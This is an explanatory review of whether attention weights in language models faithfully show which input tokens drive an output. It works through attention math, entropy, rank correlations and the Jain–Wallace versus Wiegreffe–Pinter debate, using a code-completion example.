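# Attention weights as explanations of language model outputs: does spread-out attention show what drives a decision?

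## How attention works and what a faithful explanation must show

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token, units called attention heads take information from the tokens so far, and an attention weight is the share that a head takes from one of them. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights and colour the text by them. The resulting heat map looks like an explanation because it appears to show which words the output came from.

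Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and suggested that, as a side benefit, attention might make models more interpretable. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) go further in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, calling each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". A feature vector is the model's internal representation of one piece of the input. Other researchers have disputed this view of attention weights since 2019.

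Spread-out attention is hard to interpret in code completion. Suppose a programmer is editing a Python file of about 1,000 tokens. She types `total =` and the model proposes `apply_discount(subtotal, rate)`. Her editor tints the earlier code by attention weight, and nearly the whole file turns faint yellow, including the imports, the definition of `apply_discount` forty lines up, a comment, some brackets, and a function unrelated to prices. The darkest token has a weight of 0.02. This pattern could appear if the model drew on the whole file, if three tokens determined the completion and the rest didn't matter, or if the tokens that determined it are among the palest.

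In *TokenScope*, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) present a tool that records attention weights while a model writes code, plots them for each head or as an average, and draws heat maps over whole expressions, statements or lines. They define a token's "attention mass" as the average weight it receives from all later tokens, and describe this as how much the token "continues to influence later decoding decisions". But they also call attention alone an incomplete proxy for decision-making.

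Programmers seem ready to treat attention weights as showing what drives a model's output. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) describes nine workshops with 43 software engineers, who saw a mock-up in which selecting a piece of generated code highlights earlier code, more strongly where the attention weight is larger. They generally thought the highlighting would help them understand how the model worked and improve their input. One imagined spotting a problem and thinking, "I can go back and try tweaking this part of the input". This expectation can be tested, since changing the highlighted code should change the output and changing code with no highlight should not.

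### One attention head

At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer of the model adds to it.

An attention head updates the vector at the current position, *i*, in a few steps. It multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to get a query, qᵢ. With two other learned matrices it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value vector, vⱼ, for every position *j* up to and including *i*. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) is the raw score of that position. The head divides each score by √d, where *d* is the length of the key, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

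aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with the sum over all positions m ≤ i

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. Dividing by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of the query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the model can hardly learn. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. For instance, four positions with scaled scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

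The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, W, and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*:

oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that this computation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the value vectors and the output matrix determine what it reads there and how it writes the result. An attention weight records only the first part, so a token with weight 0.1 and a long value vector can add more to the sum than a token with weight 0.7 and a value vector close to zero.

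Because the attention weights must add up to 1, a head with no useful information to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text (an attention sink). The same constraint means that the average weight in a file of 1,000 tokens is always 0.001, so a token with a weight of 0.02 has twenty times the average. A pale tint on the programmer's map may therefore come from the length of the file as much as from anything particular to this completion.

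### Many heads, many layers

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out how the heads combine. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs simply add together in the residual stream. After the heads comes a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at the top of the model is therefore a sum:

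final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

A last matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) and many other studies use GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of attention weights for every position. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Newer models change some details but keep the weighted sum. In Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share keys and values, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of such models.

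A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so later positions get a weight of exactly zero and no position can take information from text that comes after it. The model generates one token at a time, appending each to the input before it runs again. If `apply_discount(subtotal, rate)` comes to eight tokens, GPT-2 would compute 8 × 144 = 1,152 sets of weights to write it, and a heat map with one colour per earlier token has to combine them all.

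Attention weights are also harder to interpret above the first layer, because a position there no longer holds information about only its own token. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) make the same point in *Staying True to Your Word* about an older kind of network, where a word's attention weight applies to the word in its context, and it holds for transformers too. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies information from the definition of `apply_discount` to an opening bracket. In layer 9, another head, at the position where the model is about to write an argument, gives most of its weight to that bracket. The definition has now affected the argument, although the layer 9 head may have given the definition itself almost no weight. Ferrando and colleagues call such two-step paths virtual attention heads.

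Some influence bypasses the attention heads. The current token's vector also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues find that this path helps capture simple word pairs, such as "Barack" and "Obama". After `for i in`, a model could favour `range` partly through this path, and the attention weights would not show that contribution.

### How thinly attention spreads

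Diffuse attention is a pattern whose weight spreads over many tokens, with no large share for any of them. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that entropy is near 0 when the weight sits on very few positions and near ln *n* when it spreads broadly over *n* positions. The exponential of the entropy, exp(Hᵢ), is easier to picture. It is called the effective number of tokens, and it equals the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

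Four tokens with weights of 0.25 each have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39, and an effective number of 4. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, and the effective number is about 2.6. All four tokens still have some weight, but the head's attention is about as concentrated as if it were divided evenly among two or three tokens.

The effective number can mislead in longer texts. Suppose one token out of 1,000 has a weight of 0.5 and the other 999 share the rest evenly. The effective number is about 63, which suggests diffuse attention even though one token has half the weight. A high effective number therefore shows that attention is diffuse only when the largest weight has also been checked. Fixed cut-offs have the opposite problem, because they can miss diffuse attention. *CodeTD* (2026), which uses attention to detect faulty generated code, treats each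 weight as an "interaction force" between two tokens and illustrates the idea with a graph in which links of 0.3 or more are bold. Since a head's weights add up to 1, a token can have at most three such links to the tokens it reads from, and in a diffuse pattern it has none.

Averaging over heads can also make attention look spread out when each head's attention is concentrated. Suppose ten heads each put all their weight on a different token. Each head has an effective number of 1, but when the ten patterns are averaged, each token gets 0.1, for an effective number of 10. The programmer's yellow file might be an average of sharp patterns like these. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, warns that an average over all heads would mix attention to the evidence with attention that serves other functions, and it computes entropy before averaging.

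Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured a mean entropy of 2.013 in unmodified GPT-2, with 42% of attention on the first token. They reported an "effective support" of 11.4 tokens, although the exponential of 2.013 is only about 7.5. A gap in this direction would be expected if they took the exponential of each head's entropy and then averaged the results, since the mean of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the mean.

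Their main experiment was to disable parts of the model. When they set all the weights of a head to zero, every position gets practically the same score, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. With 70% of the heads disabled, effective support rose to roughly 51 tokens. But a disabled head's output matrix is also zero, so the head writes nothing to the residual stream, and none of the tokens it attends to affects the output through that head.

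This situation is artificial, and a working head with diffuse attention may well be gathering something from all those tokens, but entropy does not distinguish the two cases. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) similarly cautions that low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, not whether it falls on relevant positions. Entropy also does not measure how far back a model reads. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that tokens with high and low attention entropy differed reliably in how many positions they drew on, but much less reliably in how far apart those positions were. Raw entropy also tends to grow with the amount of text available, so some studies divide it by ln *n* to get a scale from 0 to 1.

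### Faithful, plausible, influential

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

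Their other example is closer to the heat map in the editor. Imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would do better at their task with the tool than without it. The highlights would still be a false account of what the model used, because the tool picks them at random. So neither user satisfaction nor even user performance shows whether an explanation is faithful. The engineers' approval in the 2022 workshops is evidence that attention maps are appealing and perhaps useful. A programmer who sees a function's definition highlighted will find that sensible because she would have looked there herself.

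Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant to the decision than others, which can be tested. If the claim is true, erasing the highest-scoring parts should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring parts should not. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be measured in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that all such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

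Erasure leads directly to a definition of influence. The influence of a token, or of a set of tokens, is the change in the model's output when someone removes or replaces it. In the simplest version, which Ferrando and colleagues give, it is a difference between two probabilities:

influence of t = P(output | full input) − P(output | input without t)

If deleting the definition of `apply_discount` lowers the probability the model gives that name from 0.90 to 0.25, the definition has an influence of 0.65. If deleting the unrelated function leaves the probability at 0.90, that function has no influence, no matter how much attention it received.

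The mention of sets is necessary because parts of the input can substitute for one another. Suppose the file contains two earlier calls to `apply_discount`. Deleting either one may change nothing, because the model can still copy from the other, but deleting both changes the output a great deal. Heat maps handle this badly because they assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, which is often false in code. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it.

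Influence in this sense is causal, whereas an attention weight is a measurement from a single run of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes methods that describe a model from methods that intervene on it, and notes that description is often a good way to find out where to intervene. A file with part of its text removed may be unlike anything the model has seen, but removal at least tests what the engineer with the tweaked input cared about. Overwriting the attention weights by hand while leaving the text alone tests whether the output depends on the weights, not whether it depends on a token.

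### Comparing weights with influence

With an attention weight and an influence score for every token, one can ask how well the two agree. Their scales differ, so researchers often compare the order in which they put the tokens. Here are invented figures for a model that is about to continue `def net(price, rate): return`, with five of the tokens in view:

| Token | Attention weight | Rank | Influence | Rank |
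|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rate` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| `price` | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| `net` | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 | 3 |
| `:` | 0.15 | 4 | 0.01 | 5 |
| `(` | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference *d* between a token's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares over all *n* tokens:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula assumes no ties. In the table, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

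Kendall's τ is a common alternative. It is the number of token pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the table, eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so τ = 0.6. Spearman's ρ for the same data is 0.8, so a τ from one study can't be compared directly with a ρ from another.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the weights. If `rate` had a weight of 0.9 and the other four shared the remaining 0.1 in the same order as before, both correlations would be unchanged. Long inputs make this worse. If only five tokens in a file of 1,000 influence the completion, and attention ranks those five at the top in the right order, ρ is still only roughly 0.02, because the other 995 have tiny weights and tiny influences in more or less random order. *Head Dimension Matters*, which compares attention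 maps from different stages of training on texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, avoids this problem by suppressing rank differences beyond the 10,000 positions with the most attention. A low correlation under diffuse attention can therefore come from a bad map or from a long tail, and telling which requires a removal experiment on the top-ranked tokens.

### Four positions

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that attention weights do not explain predictions, since the weights agree only weakly with other measures of importance and very different weights can produce the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year that weights can still explain a prediction. As Tutek and Šnajder summarise their argument, one explanation does not rule out another, and models seldom learn the contrived alternative weights through training. Advocates of removal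 and replacement prefer to measure influence directly and treat attention as at most a hint about where to look. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) keep the weights but correct them for the length of each value vector and for whether it points with or against the output it contributes to.

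## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights show what a prediction depends on. Serrano and Smith independently did the same in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). Both teams worked with small recurrent networks, mostly text classifiers, so their results don't automatically carry over to transformers. But their tests have shaped the debate ever since, and other researchers have tried several of them on transformers.

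In its strongest form, the argument is roughly that if attention weights explained a prediction, they would agree with other evidence about which words mattered. Changing the weights, or removing the words with the largest weights, would also change the prediction. Often none of this happens, and there are more direct ways to measure which words mattered.

### Weak agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, spotting diabetes in hospital records, and answering questions about news articles and very short stories.

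They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second is the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The table gives the average Kendall's τ for some of their datasets, with separate figures for each predicted class in datasets that have two.

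| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball, hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| No diabetes, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Short stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

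If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For baseball posts, the figure is 54%.

The last column is for a simpler model that computes each word's vector without using the other words, and its attention weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because its vector for one word can carry information from all the others, while a heat map assigns the weight to that word alone. Transformer vectors above the first layer can also carry information from other words, so switching to a transformer doesn't obviously help.

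Jain and Wallace considered whether the long tail of irrelevant words could explain the low correlations. They replied that the tail should have lowered all the correlations, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This reply is decent but incomplete, because two measures of influence might agree about the tail for reasons that have nothing to do with attention. Jain and Wallace also concede that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

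*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues, who argue that agreement between methods is a poor test because it assumes that one of them is nearly right. They found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. The objection weakens the comparison with gradients more than the comparison with leave-one-out scores, which measure what happened when a word was missing.

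### Different weights, same prediction

In the best-known part of their paper, Jain and Wallace replace the attention weights. One of their examples is a scathing film review that the BiLSTM scores at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Most of the attention is on "waste", which seems a sensible reason for the verdict. They then found another set of weights that highlights "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so neither set of weights should be read as the reason.

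They did this systematically in two ways. In the simpler experiment, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For the scathing review, it was 0.006. A small change means little when attention is diffuse, because shuffling nearly equal weights hardly changes them. But Jain and Wallace also found many texts where one word had a large weight and shuffling still barely changed the output.

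In the other experiment, they searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to ln 2, about 0.69, for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. Alternatives were slightly harder to find when the original attention was concentrated, which suggests that the argument applies, if anything, more strongly to diffuse attention.

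The main exception was when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Changing the attention weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words in the record clearly indicate the diagnosis. So attention can behave as an explanation should when the evidence is concentrated in a few decisive words. The evidence is much less concentrated when a line of code depends on many earlier tokens.

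Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and replaced only the attention weights, so the second heat map shows that the prediction doesn't depend on this particular pattern of weights. It doesn't show that the model could have done without "waste", because in a BiLSTM the vector for "was" may already contain much of the information from "waste". The result still undermines the claim that the model made its prediction because it attended to "waste", though Wiegreffe and Pinter object that such weights are contrived. Researchers have also trained models so that their attention hides a feature they rely on.

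### Removing what gets the most attention

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights rank the vectors that the attention layer receives by importance. This is an easier test to pass than whether the weights lead back to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Most of the results they discuss for removing a single vector come from a network that builds a vector for each sentence and then attends to the sentences. They set one sentence's weight to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1, and looked at the new output.

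Removing the sentence with the most attention nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near ties. This is evidence in favour of attention as an explanation. But the difference between the two effects was often tiny, even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random one's. Across the four datasets, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class in roughly 9 to 14% of texts, and in 84 to 90% neither removal changed it.

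Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often repeated. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. They were still surprised, because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer.

They then removed items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the class changed. If attention ranked the items well, this should take few removals. For comparison, they removed items at random, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than random order, but often needed clearly more than the gradient order. In all 16 models they tested whose word or sentence vectors included some context, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention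 order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

Some of the models attended directly to all the words of a text, often several hundred. Serrano and Smith removed words in descending order of attention weight, and often had to remove a very large share, including many with small weights, before the predicted class changed. The few words with the highest weights, which a heat map would colour darkest, were often not the reason for the decision.

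The results depended heavily on how much context the vectors carried. When each word's vector drew only on the two words on either side, decisions changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent network. When the vectors carried no context, decisions changed after even fewer removals, and ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model.

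### What the weights leave out

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) work out mathematically why the methods disagree. They analyze a much simplified transformer that sorts texts into two classes. It has one layer with several attention heads, no feed-forward blocks and no skip connections. Only a special classification token gathers information from the other positions. A linear layer turns the heads' outputs into a number *f*, and the model classifies the text as positive if *f* is above zero.

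With a single head, the prediction is a weighted sum:

f = Σₜ aₜcₜ, where cₜ = w·vₜ

Here aₜ is the attention weight of token *t*, vₜ is its value vector, and *w* is the final layer. The token's contribution before weighting, cₜ, may be positive, negative or zero. The attention weight scales this contribution but does not determine its sign. If cₜ is zero, the token adds nothing to the sum, however much attention it gets.

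Lopardo and colleagues then derive the gradient of *f* with respect to a token's input vector. For one head it comes to:

gradient for t = aₜ [Vᵀw + ((cₜ − f)/√d) Kᵀq]

*V* and *K* are the matrices that produce the value vectors and keys, *q* is the query, and *d* is the length of the key. The term Vᵀw reflects how changing the token changes its vote. The other term reflects how changing the token changes the attention it gets, which matters only if its vote differs from the weighted average *f*. The whole expression is multiplied by aₜ, so attention and gradients should correlate somewhat in a model this simple. But the gradient, unlike the attention weights, also depends on the final layer.

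LIME, a popular method for explaining predictions, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, runs the model on many such versions of the text, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that the score LIME gives to a token is approximately:

LIME score of t ≈ 1.5 (aₜcₜ − aₕcₕ)

The second product is the placeholder's attention weight multiplied by its vote at the same position. The LIME score therefore depends on the direction of the vote, and is near zero for a token that contributes about as much as the placeholder would.

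In one example, a text contains the words "popular" and "questionable". Attention ranks "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods do. LIME and one version of the gradient method also show that "questionable" counts against a positive verdict. Attention can't show this because its weights are never negative.

The same weighted sum helps to explain Serrano and Smith's results, because their models also end with an attention layer followed by a linear one. If token *t* is removed and the other weights are scaled up, a little algebra gives the change in a class's score:

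f − f′ = aₜ(cₜ − f) / (1 − aₜ)

Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If all three votes are +3, then *f* is 3, and removing the top sentence leaves it at 3. If the votes are +3, −1 and −1, then *f* is 1.4, and removing the top sentence lowers it to −1. The attention map is the same in both cases, but the top sentence's influence is zero in the first and 2.4 in the second.

By the same formula, if attention is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each has a weight of 0.005, and removing any one moves the score by only about 0.5% of the gap between its vote and the average. Many tokens would then have to be removed before the decision changed, even if attention ranked them perfectly. So the large number of removals in Serrano and Smith's experiments is, by itself, weak evidence against attention. Their finding that ranking tokens by gradient often required fewer removals is better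 evidence.

All of this is exact or nearly exact for one layer, but Lopardo and colleagues caution that their approximations may get worse in deeper networks. Their result is also consistent with Cunningham and Cirone's argument for correcting the weights rather than discarding them.

### Why not measure importance directly?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) think the debate has skipped the obvious question of why people should use attention as an explanation at all when input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are available. Most people who use attention this way want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and most of them are developers who need an accurate answer rather than a convincing one. Input attribution methods exist for this purpose.

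Saliency methods usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to do that could use them as the explanation instead.

Several methods estimate how much each word matters to the output. The simplest uses the size of the gradient for each word, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input vector. A model can be sensitive to a word that contributed little, so another method multiplies the gradient by the input vector to estimate the word's contribution. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for an important word.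 Occlusion resembles the leave-one-out score but blanks each word out instead of deleting it.

Convenience is a weak argument for attention too, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the model. For the programmer with the 1,000-token file, this would score every token in the file with respect to, say, the name `apply_discount`. Occlusion takes much more computation, since blanking out each token separately requires 1,001 runs of the model.

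But attribution methods have problems of their own. Chaszczewicz recounts a 2018 experiment on image classifiers in which many such methods produced sensible-looking maps even for models trained on random labels, and only two passed all the checks. Bastings and Filippova themselves warn that blanking out a word can produce a text unlike the training data. They also doubt that any list of scores for single words can fully explain a complicated model. They argue persuasively about which question to ask, but that doesn't guarantee a correct answer from any given attribution method.

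They also limit their claim to one purpose. They think that studying what attention does inside a model is worthwhile and that attention may be useful to others for other purposes. They mention a study in which people finished a task faster with attention maps whose weights had been trained with supervision.

### Which findings hold for transformers?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that alternative weights exist in transformers too. Once a text has more than a certain number of tokens, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output from a head. A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, each with a fixed number of entries (64 in BERT, an early transformer). When there are many more tokens than entries, some value vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between them without changing the sum.

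Different attention weights can produce the same weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose the value vectors have one entry each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a sum of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, with *n* tokens and value vectors of length *d*, the weights can shift in at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent directions without changing the sum. For a file of 1,000 tokens and value vectors of length 64, that is 935 directions. How far the weights can shift depends on the original weights, and there may be very little room when nearly all the weight is on one token.

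Brunner and colleagues also subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. The remainder, which they call effective attention, resembles the raw weights less as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights have a conspicuous peak on the token that separates sentences, which disappears in effective attention.

This proof considers only how a head combines the value vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the length of the keys also matters, because a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys and may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights.

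Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the conclusion that attention has no explanatory role. They point out that the 2019 experiments did not use full transformers. They also define "efficient attention", a corrected version of the weights that is identical for all sets of weights that give the same head output. In their experiments, replacing one efficient pattern with another changed the predictions.

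That is a fair answer to the claim that attention makes no difference, but it gives less support to heat maps. Efficient attention keeps only the part of the weights that the head's output determines, so it must change when the output does. Naim and Asher also say that the corrected weights can never be negative, which would make them easy to display. The three-token case contradicts this, because weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 become about −0.15, 0.33 and 0.82.

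Better evidence for the sceptics comes from alternative attention patterns that arise in training rather than being set by hand. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, which resemble code. The natural solution is to keep track of the last bracket that is still open, and attention might be expected to focus on it. All the two-layer models they display reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed widely and typically did not match this solution. Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with completely uniform attention, because the contributions of matching brackets can cancel out, leaving only the open ones. On this task, attention can therefore be spread evenly even when the prediction depends on one particular bracket.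 However, the models are tiny and the language is artificial.

The shuffling result, by contrast, did not carry over to transformers. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) first repeated the test on recurrent networks. Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on film reviews and by 41 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while translation failed almost completely. They then shuffled the weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, and performance dropped substantially on every kind of task, including classifying single texts. Transformers clearly need their attention weights, but a model can break when its weights are scrambled even if the largest weight does not mark the most influential token. The finding therefore removes one argument against attention maps without showing that the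 maps are right.

The evidence on ranking is thinner. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Abnar and Zuidema, who found that raw attention in transformers agrees less well with gradient and ablation scores than a version that traces attention through all the layers. *Grad-SAM* (2022) describes an experiment similar to Serrano and Smith's, in which BERT sees only the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest. On four news items, too few to settle much, BERT gave a wrong answer when attention alone selected the tokens but kept its right answer when attention was combined with gradients. Serrano and Smith also warned that counting changed decisions may not work for language models, where almost any removal might change the next word.

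Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, hoping to help the models use earlier context. Average attention to these tokens, measured five tokens back, rose by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model did no better or worse, the larger Llama model seemed to do slightly worse, and a fourth model showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Replacing such words in the text did affect predictions, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they get.

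The experiment was small, with two runs for each Llama model, and it changed attention only modestly. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by about 7.4, so one would expect attention to rise by much more than 24% unless these tokens already had most of it. A larger change in attention might have had a clearer effect.

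## The case that attention weights can explain predictions

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the sceptics' evidence that attention correlates only weakly with gradients. They criticise the experiment in which Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" in a scathing film review and got the same score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that nobody had shown a model that would produce the second set of weights. An attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights for each review separately. An average review in that dataset has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that a search over 179 weights can match it. They also point out that the more open-ended question-answering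 task on CNN articles was much harder to manipulate by shuffling.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also think that Jain and Wallace demand too much of an explanation. They write that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Whether that is enough depends on what "explanation" means. Some researchers mean only a plausible account of a decision. A second plausible account doesn't make the first less plausible, but people have to judge plausibility, and Jain and Wallace didn't ask anyone to. Others mean transparency, and attention weights are at least a part of the model's computation that people can read. In the strictest sense, attention weights explain a prediction only if high weights on certain words led the model to make it. This is what Jain and Wallace were asking about, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights would matter here, as long as the alternatives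 come from a trained model.

### Does the task need attention at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the same kind of recurrent network, an LSTM, with its attention frozen at equal weights, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for telling business news from world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They dropped both datasets from their later tests and kept SST, a set of short film reviews, as a borderline case.

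The result shows that a network can do these tasks without learned attention, but not that a network trained with attention ignores it. Tutek and Šnajder trained similar networks in the normal way and made the weights equal only after training. The table compares their drops in F1, on a 100-point scale, with those of Wiegreffe and Pinter.

| Task | Equal weights throughout training | Equal weights imposed after training |
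|---|---|---|
| Business or world news | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Hockey or baseball | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| Film reviews (SST) | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −2.3 | −10.0 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | −3.9 | −21.6 |
| Diabetes | −6.9 | F1 drops to 0 |

With a different formula for the attention scores, the drop on hockey and baseball was 35.2 points. Vashishth and colleagues found the same kind of gap on review and news datasets, where equal weights lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points on average if the network had trained with them and by 3.9 points if it had not.

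So the case for setting aside the hockey and baseball posts is weaker than it looks. The task doesn't need attention, but a network trained with attention came to depend on it, and people would be reading that network's heat map. Jain and Wallace also found some of their lowest correlations on those posts, so leaving them out favours the case for attention as an explanation.

In these networks too, the prediction is a weighted average of one contribution per token, so equal weights can work well on tasks where most tokens contribute much the same thing. Tutek and Šnajder computed what an ordinary network would predict from each token's vector alone, and found that most of these predictions were similar to the one for the whole text. On the news articles that the network classified correctly, a single token's vector gave the right class a probability of 0.89 on average. The average was 0.57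 on the anemia records, where equal weights lowered performance much more.

In the review "the plot was a waste", a recurrent network can spread the negative sentiment of "waste" to all five word vectors. If each vector gives a score of −3, the weighted average is −3 whatever the attention weights are. The attention heat map could be perfectly even, yet deleting "waste" would change all five scores. So the fact that a network does equally well with equal weights is not evidence that the words have equal influence.

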